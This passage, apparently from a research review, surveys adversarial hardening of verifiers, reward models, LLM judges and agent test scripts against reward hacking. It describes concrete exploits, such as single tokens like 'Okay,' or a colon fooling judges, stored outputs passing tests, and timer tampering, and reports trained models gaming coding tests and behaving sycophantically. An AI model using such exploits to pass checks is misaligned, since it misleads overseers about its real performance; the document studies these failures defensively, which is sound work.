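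A signed or gated attack counted as successful once 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and its wrong solutions scored as high, on average, as the helpful prover's correct ones from the same round. A score-only attack counted as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

Attackers generally needed more training steps to succeed in later rounds, and larger verifiers, measured by pretraining compute, were harder to exploit. At 1/100 of the prover's size, no verifier from after round 0 was broken within 8,000 steps. At 1/1,000, the signed and score-only attackers kept finding exploits until round 4. The successes against round-0 verifiers, which had seen only the base prover's solutions, are the control without hardening.

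For the verifiers at 1/100, however, test scores reached their ceiling after one round of adversarial data, so the test cannot distinguish a round-1 verifier from a round-4 one. A longer attack might have fooled both. The provers in this experiment trained for 4,000 steps per round, so the test attackers had only about twice as long.

Because the success criterion compares averages, a prover could write many wrong solutions that outscore correct ones and still fail the test if its other wrong solutions scored badly. The threshold also changes each round with the helpful prover's scores, so an attack can take longer partly because the helpful prover has become more convincing.

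In a second test, which doesn't rely on averages, Kirchner and colleagues sampled up to 2,560 solutions per problem from the helpful prover, kept equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones, and checked how often the solution the verifier scored highest was correct. That rate also rose over the rounds. But they paired each verifier with the prover from the same round, so some of the gain may have come from solutions that were easier to judge.

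Examples of what still fooled the verifier suggest that it learned to reject the crudest attacks. Late in round 0, a successful sneaky solution about the length of three exams included the claims that 3 × 60 = 150 and that 150 − 110 = 33. Late in round 3, a solution about the cost of paint was sensible except for one division. It gave 1,150 / 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875, and so bought four gallons instead of three. In GPT-4's ratings of small portions of the sneaky solutions, the average portion also became more valid over the rounds, while the worst portion of each solution stayed clearly flawed. People with a time limit became worse at spotting the errors too, though Kirchner and colleagues warn that this came from a pilot study with design flaws, in which ten judges saw the rounds in order over a month.

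### When more rounds did not help

Very small and very large verifiers gained little robustness. When the verifier was 1/10,000 of the prover's size, training became unstable and the prover learned to write filler. When asked the age of a girl's father, it repeatedly wrote that it would introduce "some useful concepts" and then concluded that he had paid 385 dollars. A verifier the same size as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a sneaky prover can more easily simulate the mistakes of a verifier much like itself, but they do not rule out badly chosen training settings as the cause.

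The main setting the researchers tuned was the share of each earlier round's solutions in the verifier's training data. They chose it by checking whether the robustness of the verifier at 1/1,000 rose from round to round during training, then reused it for the other sizes. A rise at 1/1,000 is therefore partly a result of how they chose the setting. The gains at 1/100 don't have this problem. The sizes and rewards that did badly might have done better with settings of their own.

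With the gated reward, the verifier at first became easier to fool, despite training on more adversarial data. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool it fell between rounds 1 and 3 and began to rise only from round 5. Kirchner and colleagues attribute this to the prover's two roles quickly settling into distinct styles under this reward, which lets a verifier separate correct from incorrect solutions by style alone.

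To test this, they trained a very small network to guess whether the helpful or the sneaky prover had written a solution. They scored it by the chance that it would rank a random helpful solution above a random sneaky one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. With the signed reward, the score came close to 1 by the end of the first round and stayed near 0.5 throughout the last round. By then the sneaky solutions no longer had an obvious style, and the verifier had to find another way to tell right from wrong. With the gated reward, the two roles were easy to separate throughout.

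This is the study's best evidence about why the signed reward worked. A sneaky prover that is easy to recognise teaches the verifier to recognise that prover, which doesn't help against the next one. Other researchers have since designed the game to prevent this. In *Prover-Verifier Games for AI Control*, the sneaky prover sees the helpful solution before writing its own and can copy its style, and the resulting verifier generalised better to stronger attackers from outside training. Similarly, *SPC* (2025) trains a critic to detect when a "sneaky generator" has turned one correct step of a solution into an incorrect one. Everything before that step is the same in the honest and sneaky versions, so the critic has little style to go by.

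Kirchner and colleagues got mixed results when they also used the score-only reward for training. In each round they trained a prover on the verifier's score until its accuracy dropped below 20%, then added correct and incorrect solutions from the whole run to the verifier's data. Later verifiers generally withstood this kind of prover for longer, with some decline for verifiers 1/1,000 of the prover's size. But when they attacked verifiers of two sizes with signed and gated provers, robustness increased in only some cases.

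Protection therefore seems to transfer better in one direction. Verifiers trained against signed provers became harder for score-only provers to exploit, but training against score-only provers did not reliably protect verifiers from signed ones. One possible reason is that a score-only prover can raise its score by solving the problem and writes wrong solutions only when it drifts into them, so it may search for exploits less thoroughly than a prover that gets no reward for a right answer.

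### What the tests held out

Kirchner and colleagues describe their results as showing robustness to test attacks that differ from the training attacks. The attacks differ mainly in the reward, and one of the three attackers used the training reward. The test problems were new to the verifier but came from the same dataset of grade-school maths. All three attackers came from the same model family as the provers in training and used the same search method, reinforcement learning.

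A new reward does not necessarily lead to new exploits, and step counts cannot show whether it did. To find out, someone would have to sort the successful solutions into exploit classes and check whether any class is absent from the training data.

The step counts are evidence against the most pessimistic reading, that each round only patched the exploits that appeared in it, because a fresh attacker should then have needed about as long in round 3 as in round 1. But a version of patching still fits the data. Every sneaky prover starts from the same model, so it probably finds exploits in roughly the same order. Training could close the exploits that this model finds first, so that it takes longer to reach the next one, while an attacker from another model family, or a person, might still find an open exploit almost immediately.

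Kirchner and colleagues call their attacks "far from complete" and see no simple way to tell whether a verifier resists every sneaky prover in the model family. They say a fuller evaluation would add other kinds of common attacks, both with and without access to the verifier's weights. They do claim that training an adversarial prover against a later verifier will generally take more computing power. This is the middle of the three possible outcomes of hardening, in which exploits remain but take longer to find, and the evidence supports it for this kind of attacker.

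### Smaller models, and an attacker that gave out

Checkability training lowers the prover's accuracy. In the original experiments, the helpful prover solved about 60% of the test problems, while a prover trained only to be correct solved about 80%. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid this loss by splitting the prover in two. They train a solver only for correctness and then freeze it, and a translator rewrites its solutions in a form the verifier can check. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers. Their models were much smaller than those in the original experiments, with Llama-2-7b-chat for the solver and translators and Qwen2-1.5B for the verifier.

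The split preserved accuracy, with the translator's answers right 56.9% of the time and the solver's 57.0%. Its effect on robustness is much less clear. Kim and Lee ran eight rounds but published a comparison of only the first two. The sneaky translator needed more steps in round 2 than in round 1.

Kim and Lee also reproduced the original game, which has no separate solver, as a baseline. Its helpful prover reached only 22.3% accuracy. In round 4, the sneaky prover could not get scores from the verifier as high as the helpful prover's within eight passes through the training data, and they ended the run there. Either the verifier had become hard to fool, or the sneaky prover was too weak to fool it.

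Two facts suggest that the verifier became harder to fool. The same kind of attacker had succeeded in earlier rounds, so it was capable of finding exploits. Kim and Lee also gave the sneaky prover the correct answer, so it didn't have to solve the problem to know which answer to avoid.

However, the attacker was a small model trained with a rank-1 update, which changes the model's weights in only a very restricted way. Kim and Lee chose this method based on recent results for reinforcement learning. The attacker wrote four solutions per problem. The bar was again the helpful prover's average score, so the attacker's failure does not mean that the verifier rejected every wrong solution. Nobody trained a separate attacker against the round-4 verifier afterwards.

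An attacker can also fail against a verifier that was never hardened. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a larger model (Sonnet 4.6) had the right answer to a hard science question and instructions to defend a wrong one for up to 12 rounds of discussion with a smaller model (Haiku 4.5). The smaller model, which had no special training for the task, accepted the wrong answer in only 12 of 198 runs. When the prover was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, the verifier accepted the wrong answer in 18 of 198 runs. Both provers followed a prompt and did not learn from their failures, and the paper includes an explicit caveat that the two rates do not estimate how often an adaptive prover would succeed. A hardened verifier with a 6% error rate against attackers like these might have had the same rate before hardening.

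One pair of sample solutions from the decoupled game raises a further doubt about what the verifiers learn. The problem asks how many books a library lent in total if it lent 42 yesterday and three times as many today. By round 8, the honest translator calculates that the library lent 126 books today, then answers 168 without writing out the addition. The sneaky translator writes nearly the same two steps and answers 126. The steps no longer distinguish the right solution from the wrong one, so a verifier that scores this pair correctly has to do the addition itself, which it can on a problem this easy. A verifier that works this way would be hard to fool with any argument, familiar or new, but only on problems it can already solve, and a prover is most useful on problems the verifier can't solve.

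Training a second attacker against both the round-1 and round-4 verifiers would help decide between the two explanations for the round-4 result. The attacker could be a larger model, or the same model with unrestricted weight updates.

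## Do adversarially trained reward models resist new exploits?

A reward model is a learned verifier for open-ended answers, such as advice or essays. Developers usually train it on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Open-ended questions have no answer key, so there is no definitive way to check whether a high score was deserved.

Checkability training used an answer key to label each new attack as wrong before the verifier trained on it. Hardening a reward model requires another way to identify exploits, and any exploit that this method misses never reaches the training data.

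### A second reward model in place of the answer key

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues' method, Adv-RM (*Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, 2025), uses disagreement between two reward models as a sign of error. If one model gives an answer a high score and the other gives it a very low one, at least one is wrong, and the answer is probably unlike anything in the preference data.

The attacker is a language model that learns by reinforcement learning to produce such answers. Let $R_1$ be the score from the model under attack and $R_2$ the score from the second model, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let $T(x)$ be the average $R_1$ of ordinary answers to prompt $x$. The attacker's reward is

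$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is large enough that the second case always pays less. Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. An answer that scores 1 with the target and −2 with the second model earns 21, while a good answer that scores 2 and 1.5 earns −13. The attacker therefore gains most from answers that the second model rates very badly, as long as the target rates them above average. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two scores equal weight, the attack success rate fell from 93% to 16%.

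An attack enters the training set only if the target scores it above the threshold and the disagreement is at least 1.96 standard deviations above what ordinary answers produce. The size of the disagreement matters because, in an artificial set-up where a larger reward model's scores were treated as the truth, disagreement had almost no correlation with the quality of ordinary answers (−0.05) but a strong negative one with the quality of the attacker's answers (−0.70).

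The method pairs each attack it keeps with an above-average ordinary answer to the same prompt and labels the ordinary answer as better. It adds about 1,000 of these preference pairs to the original data, trains a new reward model from scratch and attacks it again. This works without anyone knowing what the exploit is, and the attacker found a different one in each of three leading reward models. One gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human judges agreed that the attack had succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases respectively.

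### How long the hardened model lasted

After two rounds of Adv-RM, the attack stopped working. Each round trains the attacker again from the same language model, so the hardened reward model withstood a fresh attacker that used the same search method. But the attacker loses reward when the second model's score, $R_2$, is high, so it can find only errors that the second model does not share. Reward models trained on similar human preferences may well all overrate long answers, and two rounds of Adv-RM would leave that bias in place. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses errors common to all the reward models.

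They also ran ordinary reinforcement learning against the hardened model. The prover earns reward for a high score, minus a penalty for drifting far from its starting point, much like the "goodharting" attacker in checkability training. With a conventional reward model, separate judge models rated the prover's answers best after about 80 training steps and worse after that. With the hardened one, the answers stayed better than the starting model's for two to three times as many steps. In the artificial set-up, peak quality was only slightly higher than with the conventional reward model, so most of the benefit was a later decline. Two rounds of hardening and the final training run took 672 GPU-hours in total, compared with 224 for the conventional procedure.

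Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the resulting prover worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the pairs are too similar and that the reward model overfits to them.

### Training on some edits and testing on others

Bukharin and colleagues did not test the hardened model against a quite different search method. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) ran this kind of test in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, covering reward models and two kinds of search-engine model, retrievers (which find candidate passages) and rerankers (which sort them). All three score text, so the same attacks apply to each.

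Their search-based attacks on reward models take an answer that people rejected and edit it until it outscores the preferred one. Each step tries 256 edited versions and keeps the best, for up to 512 steps. One family of attacks uses crude edits, such as swapping letters or deleting words. Another uses the model's weights to choose which words to replace. A third uses a separate language model to suggest replacements that fit the context. A further attack, without search, inserts an unrelated sentence into a good answer and succeeds if the score rises at all.

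Tamber and colleagues trained some models against one kind of attack and others against a combination. The combination included the crude edits, the weight-guided swaps, the inserted sentences and small disturbances to the model's internal representation of the words. None of the training included the context-fitting swaps, so these were a held-out family throughout. The results for the reward model were as follows, with a failed attack counted as 512 steps in the averages:

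| Attack | In the combined training? | Success before | Success after | Average steps before | Average steps after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crude edits | Yes | 93.3% | 62.7% | 98 | 276 |
| Weight-guided swaps | Yes | 95.3% | 64.7% | 94 | 272 |
| Context-fitting swaps | No | 99.3% | 97.0% | 49 | 83 |
| Inserted sentence | Yes | 2.33% | 0.03% | n/a | n/a |

Adversarial training nearly tripled the average number of steps an attack took for the two edit families it included. For the held-out family, the number rose by about 70%, and almost every attack still succeeded. Some robustness therefore carried over, but only enough to slow the attacker down. Tamber and colleagues warn that smaller attack budgets made their models look more robust than they were.

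Robustness carried over best between similar attacks. Training only on weight-guided swaps cut the success of crude edits against the reward model from 93% to 74%. Robustness carried over poorly between word edits and sentence insertions, especially for rerankers. Inserted sentences fooled a reranker trained on crude edits slightly more often than one without adversarial training (23.0% against 21.1%), whereas training on inserted sentences cut the rate to 0.2%. The reward model was an exception in one direction, since training it on inserted sentences also gave it some protection against edits.

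These tests searched for attacks on the finished models, and one attack had access to their weights, so they are much harder than replaying old attacks. However, the study assumes that a rejected answer is still the worse one after dozens of word changes. This assumption is safe for scrambled letters but less so for replacement words that fit the context, and some of the held-out attacks may have improved the answer.

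No attacker was trained by reinforcement learning to exploit the final hardened reward models, but ordinary provers were trained on them. These provers drifted less from their starting point than provers trained on the unhardened reward model. A language-model judge preferred their answers in 46.5% of comparisons and the other provers' answers in 42.5%, with the rest tied. With a stronger penalty for drifting, the split was 45.8% to 38.9%. These differences are statistically significant but small, given how much harder it had become to fool the reward model with the edits it was trained on.

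### A separate auditor

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) freeze the reward model and train a second network, the Auditor, to recognise when a high score comes from an exploit. The Auditor takes the reward model's internal activations as input. Its opponent, the Hacker, is a language model that is rewarded for high scores and penalised when the Auditor detects an exploit. The two train in turns, and a store of past attacks that the Auditor missed keeps it from forgetting them.

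For each prompt, the preference data contains a preferred answer and a rejected one. Beigi and colleagues calculate an excess $G$, which is how far the Hacker's answer outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores. If the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred one 3 and the Hacker's 5, $G$ is 1. They also calculate an alignment $C$, from −1 to 1, which measures whether the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred answer does in activation space. The suspicion score is $(1-C)\,G$, so in this example it is 0.1 if $C$ is 0.9 and 0.9 if $C$ is 0.1. Answers with high suspicion scores become the Auditor's examples of exploits.

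After training, the Auditor estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine, and the prover's reward $R$ becomes $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79% of its reward, and one with $A = 0.21$ keeps about 4%.

Beigi and colleagues tested this on three kinds of exploit: sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy), padding answers, and gaming the tests in coding tasks. After ordinary reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-8B had a sycophancy rate of 67.6% and gamed the tests in 56.9% of coding tasks. Auditing reduced these rates to 36.4% and 18.4%, with almost no change in helpfulness. Adv-RM, a comparison method, reduced them to 47.6% and 36.4%. Beigi and colleagues attribute Adv-RM's weaker results to its two reward models sharing the biases of their training data, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues acknowledged.

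Their claim of transfer rests on training the Auditor on one kind of exploit and using it against the other two. This amounts to holding out whole exploit classes:

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy rate | Answer length in tokens | Rate of gaming tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 | 51.6% |
| Code gaming | 54.8% | 246 | 19.6% |

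An Auditor trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, achieved about 90% of the improvement of an Auditor trained on the tested exploit. Against code gaming, the sycophancy Auditor achieved 31% of the improvement of an Auditor trained on code gaming, and the length Auditor achieved 23%. So protection extended to exploits the Auditor wasn't trained on, but mostly when the reward model represents the two exploits similarly.

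The code-gaming Auditor's results are harder to interpret. Auditors transferred between code gaming and either of the other exploits were close to chance at telling genuine answers from exploits (0.55 to 0.62, where 0.5 is chance). Yet the code-gaming Auditor still cut answer length by 101 tokens, more than half the length Auditor's reduction. A poor Auditor may shrink all rewards, which would weaken training and so reduce every kind of exploit. The transfer results don't include helpfulness, so they can't rule this out.

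In the final stage, a new prover optimised against the frozen Auditor. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor can cope because the Hacker had already put it under more pressure by trying to evade it. That is plausible for the Hacker's own tricks, but they don't report training a new Hacker against the finished Auditor, and they didn't test the Auditor against a new search method. The final prover also still gamed the tests 18.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the model before reinforcement learning.

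### Failures that concentrate in a few patterns

A reward model's average accuracy can hide near-total failure on one class of exploits. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a benchmark of 1,203 answer pairs covering 13 exploit patterns. Each pair has a good answer and a bad one that may look at least as good. In the 784 pairs about law, policy and compliance, a language model wrote the bad answer by introducing one specific flaw into the good one while keeping its length and structure. One pattern adds invented court cases, another removes words like "generally" and "likely" so that uncertain conclusions sound certain, and a third swaps which party has to prove its case.

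Eight reward models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. One with three billion parameters got every pair right when the bad answer swapped the burden of proof, but only 21% when the bad answer removed the hedges, which is far worse than guessing. Another preferred the good answer over one with invented court cases just 34% of the time, while a model from a different family did so 98% of the time. Larger models were not consistently better. An attacker that only tried swapping the burden of proof would have found nothing wrong with most of these models.

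Liu and colleagues also propose a repair, HARVE, which involves neither an attacker nor retraining. A reward model of this type computes its score as $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the final internal representation of the answer and $w$ is a fixed list of weights. For each of the three or four patterns on which a model does worst, they take the training pairs that fool it and average the difference in $h$ between the bad answer and the good one. They then remove from $w$ the part that lies along those directions:

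$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w,$$

where $P$ projects onto the directions and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The remaining patterns serve as held-out exploit classes.

Based on the published figures for each model, the average rate of preferring the good answer rose from 62% to 86% on the repaired patterns (the paper's summary gives a gain of 21 points instead of 24). On the held-out patterns it rose from 80% to 81%. Liu and colleagues write that all eight models improved on the held-out patterns, but three got slightly worse in their published figures. The repair therefore patched whole classes of exploits, including examples not seen in training, but left other classes about as open as before.

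These tests all use fixed examples. Nobody trained an attacker against the edited reward models or used them to train a prover, and a new prover might exploit them in ways the benchmark does not cover.

### Judges that accept a colon

Some verifiers for reinforcement learning are general language models that receive a question, a reference answer and the prover's answer, then output "yes" or "no". In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that these judges can be exploited, although having the reference answer makes them seem much safer than a reward model. They discovered this when one of their training runs collapsed. The prover had stopped solving problems and wrote only phrases such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge accepted. A single colon fooled GPT-4o on up to 35% of problems in one benchmark.

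Zhao and colleagues hardened judges by adding 20,000 new examples to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Each new example was the first sentence of a model's solution, cut off before any reasoning and labelled as wrong. They then tested the judges on ten trivial answers that were not among the new examples, including punctuation marks, a blank space and the word "Solution" in several languages. The judges almost never accepted these answers, and they agreed with human graders about as often as before.

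Some of this robustness existed before the hardening. An earlier judge, trained from the same base model on the 160,000 ordinary examples, accepted the ten trivial answers only about 0.1% of the time on one general-knowledge benchmark, so hardening had little room to improve on it. On another benchmark, the earlier judge accepted a blank space 11.5% of the time and a colon 11.0% of the time, while the hardened judge of the same size accepted them 0.1% and 2.9% of the time. The examples added for hardening were all full sentences, so the improvement on blank spaces and punctuation is evidence that the training generalised to different exploits. But the ten test answers were fixed in advance rather than found by searching for answers that fool the hardened judge.

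Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, searched for new exploits. They took continuations of up to seven tokens to which a judge assigns high probability at the point where the answer goes, and kept those that changed its verdict from "no" to "yes". This finds natural-looking text that a prover might produce during training. "Okay," alone made one judge with 30 billion parameters accept 50% to 87% of the wrong answers it would otherwise have rejected, depending on the dataset.

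On 2% to 10% of problems, at least one of the new strings worked against Zhao and colleagues' hardened judge, whereas the ten original strings worked on almost none. The new strings came from searches against other judges, so a search aimed at the hardened judge might do better. Li and colleagues found this with a different judge, which accepted strings from the shared pool on less than 4% of problems but accepted an attack built for it on 32% of the problems in one dataset. However, the new strings had no effect on the hardened judge when Li and colleagues appended them to a complete wrong solution instead of submitting them alone.

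They also hardened judges of their own, and one case shows how patching can look like robustness. Omni-Judge, a specialised judge built on Llama, accepted 99.1% of wrong answers when attacked with strings they had found in other Llama models. Training on a random sample of these strings reduced this to 0%. But the rate on strings from other model families was 30.4% before training and 32.3% after. Sorting the training strings into nine classes by how they fool the judge, and sampling evenly from each, lowered the held-out rate to 10.0%. That version accepted 12.3% when tested against 3,954 strings from a new search, so the search method that produced its training data could still find exploits.

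Li and colleagues then trained provers against a hardened 30-billion-parameter judge in ten runs on each of two sets of maths problems, without giving the provers any of the strings. With the unhardened judge, training collapsed into wrong answers that the judge accepted in five of the ten runs on one set and three of the ten on the other. No run with the hardened judge collapsed. This is good evidence that hardening helped against an ordinary prover, but zero collapses in ten runs is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 26%.

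## What happens when test scripts are attacked and repaired in a loop?

When an attacker gets a wrong solution past a test script, somebody edits the code, and the edit protects against whatever its logic covers. Retraining a reward model on an exploit is different because it changes weights the model uses to score every answer, so the lesson can carry over to exploits outside the training data. For example, a function can pass a sorting test by storing the ten expected outputs. A patch that searches submissions for those outputs blocks this function, but not one that stores them in disguise. A patch that generates new lists for every run blocks the whole class of exploits that rely on stored answers.

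Language models can now write such patches without human help. Two 2026 studies, by largely the same team, tested how well the patches work against attackers that were not used to write them.

### How many test scripts an attacker can fool

*Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, published in June, begins with an audit of 1,968 command-line tasks for AI agents from five benchmarks. The researchers told three leading models to pass each task's tests without doing the task, and did not show them the test code. Of the 4,848 attempts that passed, a language model judged 75% to be exploits and the rest honest solutions. The exploits covered 323 tasks, or 16% of the total. The researchers checked the first 49 of those tasks by hand and found no false alarms.

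Many of these tasks had more than one exploit. In one task, an agent has to set up a virtual display that supports three screen resolutions. The models found three unrelated ways to pass: faking the software packages, the running process, or the tool that reports the resolutions. Patching any one of them leaves the other two open.

The count of 323 is uncertain because other papers report different totals. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026), which describes the data set from the audit, reports 331 exploitable tasks out of 1,860, after removing 108 duplicates. Zeng and colleagues count 409 out of 1,860. All three papers report the same 3,632 successful attacks, so the differences probably come from how the team confirmed and counted tasks. For Terminal Bench 2.0, a widely used set of 89 tasks, the June count is 13 and the October count is 47.

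The result also depends on the attacker. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, attacked 49 bug-fixing tasks with two models that could see the tests. With Claude Sonnet 4, the tests accepted a bug fix that behaved differently from the official one in 22.4% of tasks. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the share was 57.8%, although the difference showed on an input mentioned in the bug report in only 21.8% of tasks. The automated auditor in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) found exploits for at least 90% of the tasks in nine of ten popular agent benchmarks, often through flaws in the benchmark's overall design. The exploits in *Terminal Wrench* are specific to single tasks, which makes them harder to patch in bulk.

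### The loop step by step

In the June version of the hacker-fixer loop, the hacker has up to three attempts per round and sees a summary of each failed attempt before the next. If it succeeds, the fixer reads a record of the exploit and edits the test scripts or the environment's configuration. A third model, the solver, then tries the task honestly. If the solver fails, the loop discards the edit and shows the fixer why. If the solver passes, the edited script becomes the target of the next round. If the hacker fails all three attempts in a round, the loop ends and labels the task "robust". Otherwise, it ends after ten rounds.

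For the first eight rounds, the hacker can read the test code, which a model under evaluation would not see. The researchers reason that a weak attacker with the code may find the exploits a stronger attacker would find without it. They tell the hacker to skip exploits that nobody could plausibly discover without reading the code.

Zeng and colleagues kept this structure in October and tightened it. Their loop sets up the separate sandbox for the tests before the first round, and the fixer can both edit the tests and shorten the list of files that enter the sandbox. The loop runs for up to 15 rounds, and the hacker can read the code in every round. In addition to replaying stored solutions and making a fresh honest attempt, the loop uses a model to check for patches that weaken or hide the tests. Hardening one Terminal Bench task cost about $1.45 in model fees.

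The loop's checks don't re-run the exploit that prompted a patch, so a useless patch is discovered only if a later attack exploits the same flaw. Rajan's results suggest that useless patches are common. A model wrote new tests to catch known wrong bug fixes, and 61.9% of those tests also rejected the official fix. Another model then judged whether the tests worked. Rajan could check 61 of its claims of success by running the tests, and 30 were false. When Rajan instead kept a test only if the official fix passed it and the wrong fix failed it, the procedure produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set. Each of these tests catches one known wrong fix, but the procedure doesn't check whether it catches others.

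### A shared pool of repairs

KernelBench rewards an agent for how much faster its GPU program runs than a reference program that computes the same result. The 100 tasks in its first level share one test script and differ only in the computation, so an exploit that interferes with the timer works on all of them. Running a separate attack-and-repair loop for each task would mean finding the same patch 100 times.

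In the June study, fixers could publish general repairs to a shared pool, and fixers on other tasks copied them. Fixers on 45 tasks contributed 171 changes over the run. The final script for task 001, the multiplication of two square matrices, contains 15 of those changes, from 13 other tasks, and nothing that task 001's own fixer wrote.

Gemini 3 Flash played the hacker and the fixer, and the stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro supplied the test attacks. Some of these followed publicly reported exploits, and the others were its own ideas. On task 001 the results were:

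| Version of the test script | Success of known exploits | Success of the model's own attacks | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% |
| After round 2 | 17% | 2% | 98% |
| After round 5 | 41% | 61% | 98% |
| After round 8 | 0% | 0% | 98% |
| After round 13 (final) | 0% | 0% | 98% |

The own attacks of another strong model, Claude Opus 4.7, also fell from 61% to 0%.

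Most of the jump at round 5 came from two over-strict defences that also rejected every honest solution. To save money, the researchers had replaced the solver on KernelBench with a fixed reference solution. That solution never uses the standard method for loading a custom program, so the fixers could break the method without failing the check. The round 5 script blocked all of Gemini's own attacks and 95% of the known exploits, but it accepted no honest solutions. After the run, the researchers had a model relax the two defences and applied the same change to the earlier versions. At round 5, honest acceptance returned to 98%, and the success rate of Gemini's own attacks rose to 61%.

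From round 8 on, the relaxed scripts still blocked every test attack, which is much better evidence. But the hacker in the loop never attacked the relaxed scripts, and zero successes in a fixed set of attacks don't rule out a low but nonzero success rate.

The hacker that could read the code was still finding new exploits when the run ended after 14 rounds, even though the test attacks had stopped working by round 8. The final script therefore very likely still had exploits that the 0% result did not reflect.

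The label "robust" was even less reliable. In a run without the pool, where the hacker could not read the code, the loop stopped after two rounds because the hacker found no more exploits. But 52% of the known exploits still worked, and Opus 4.7's own attacks succeeded 61% of the time, the same rate as before hardening. Adding the pool cut the success rate of known exploits to 6%, and giving the hacker the code instead cut it to 2%.

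### When tasks have little in common

Each Terminal Bench task has its own tests, so the pool can share only the standard code around them. The June loop worked much less well on these tasks. Across 77 of them, the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's own attacks fell from 39% to 17%, but its success rate with eight publicly documented exploits fell only from 50% to 39%. On 92% of the tasks, at least one of the eight still worked after hardening.

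Acceptance of honest solutions fell from 76% to 65%. In one task, the agent has to debug a statistical model, and the fixer added tests that compare the agent's gradients (the slopes that guide the fitting) with a reference. These tests stop an attacker from faking a successful fit, but they also reject a legitimate solution that adds a penalty term to the model. Honest acceptance fell by about a seventh and the success of known exploits by about a fifth, so a good part of the drop in known exploits could have come from scripts that rejected more solutions of every kind. That could not explain why the success of the model's own attacks fell by more than half.

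Patches can also introduce new vulnerabilities. When the hacker could not read the code but the fixers still shared repairs, the success rate of the documented exploits rose from 52% to 56%. The researchers suggest that the hacker never tried attacks of this kind, so the patches did not address them, while the extra defensive code gave the attacks more to exploit. Other tasks, such as securely erasing a file inside a container, stay exploitable however long the loop runs because no script can check them.

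### Fifteen rounds against a stronger attacker

Zeng and colleagues asked whether a weak model with more rounds could protect scripts from a much stronger one. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, attacked and repaired 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Claude Opus 5 then attacked the scripts at several stages, with three attempts per task in each condition. These are its success rates per attempt:

| Stage | Honest attempts | Attacks without help | Attacks with known exploits | Attacks with the test code |
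|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Tests in a separate sandbox | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After round 2 | 92.8% | 18.3% | 10.5% | 76.8% |
| After round 5 | 91.8% | 13.1% | 7.2% | 72.9% |
| After round 10 | 91.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 67.0% |
| After round 15 | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

The sandbox, a single change made before the loop ran, provided most of the protection against known exploits. The eight exploits on the list all tamper with the programs that run the tests, which an agent cannot reach when the tests run elsewhere. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), one-off measures such as protecting the evaluation and restricting file access similarly cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success stayed at about 83%.

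The sandbox hardly affected an attacker with the test code. Only the rounds of attack and repair lowered that attacker's success rate, by 19 percentage points in the first two rounds and by about one point per round after that. At that pace, reaching zero would take about 60 more rounds. The pace probably would not hold, because the loop drops a task once Luna can no longer break it, even if Opus 5 still can.

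In one KernelBench task, the early attacks tampered with the reference answers. Later attacks returned correct results when the script checked correctness but did almost no work when it measured speed. After five accepted patches, the hacker failed three times and the loop labelled the task "robust". Opus 5 then found another exploit, which moved the computation to a processor that the timer did not measure.

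The pattern was similar for the other attackers and benchmarks. When attackers had the test code, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate on Terminal Bench fell from 82.4% to 49.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 83.3% to 40.2%. On 155 automatically generated tasks from the SETA collection, Opus 5's success rate fell from 90.1% to 35.1% without the code and from 98.9% to 74.2% with it.

Zeng and colleagues chose the 102 tasks because Luna could both solve and exploit them, so the rates do not apply to Terminal Bench as a whole. The loop may do worse on tasks that are too hard for the hardening model.

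### One repair or many

Zeng and colleagues also tried a faster alternative to the loop, collecting many exploits and fixing them all at once. Luna attacked the sandboxed version of each script up to 45 times, stopping after 15 successes, and the fixer then wrote a single repair. With the usual checks on honest solutions, Opus 5 then succeeded in 24.5% of its attacks without help and 83.3% with the test code. After fifteen rounds of the loop, those rates were 12.1% and 63.1%.

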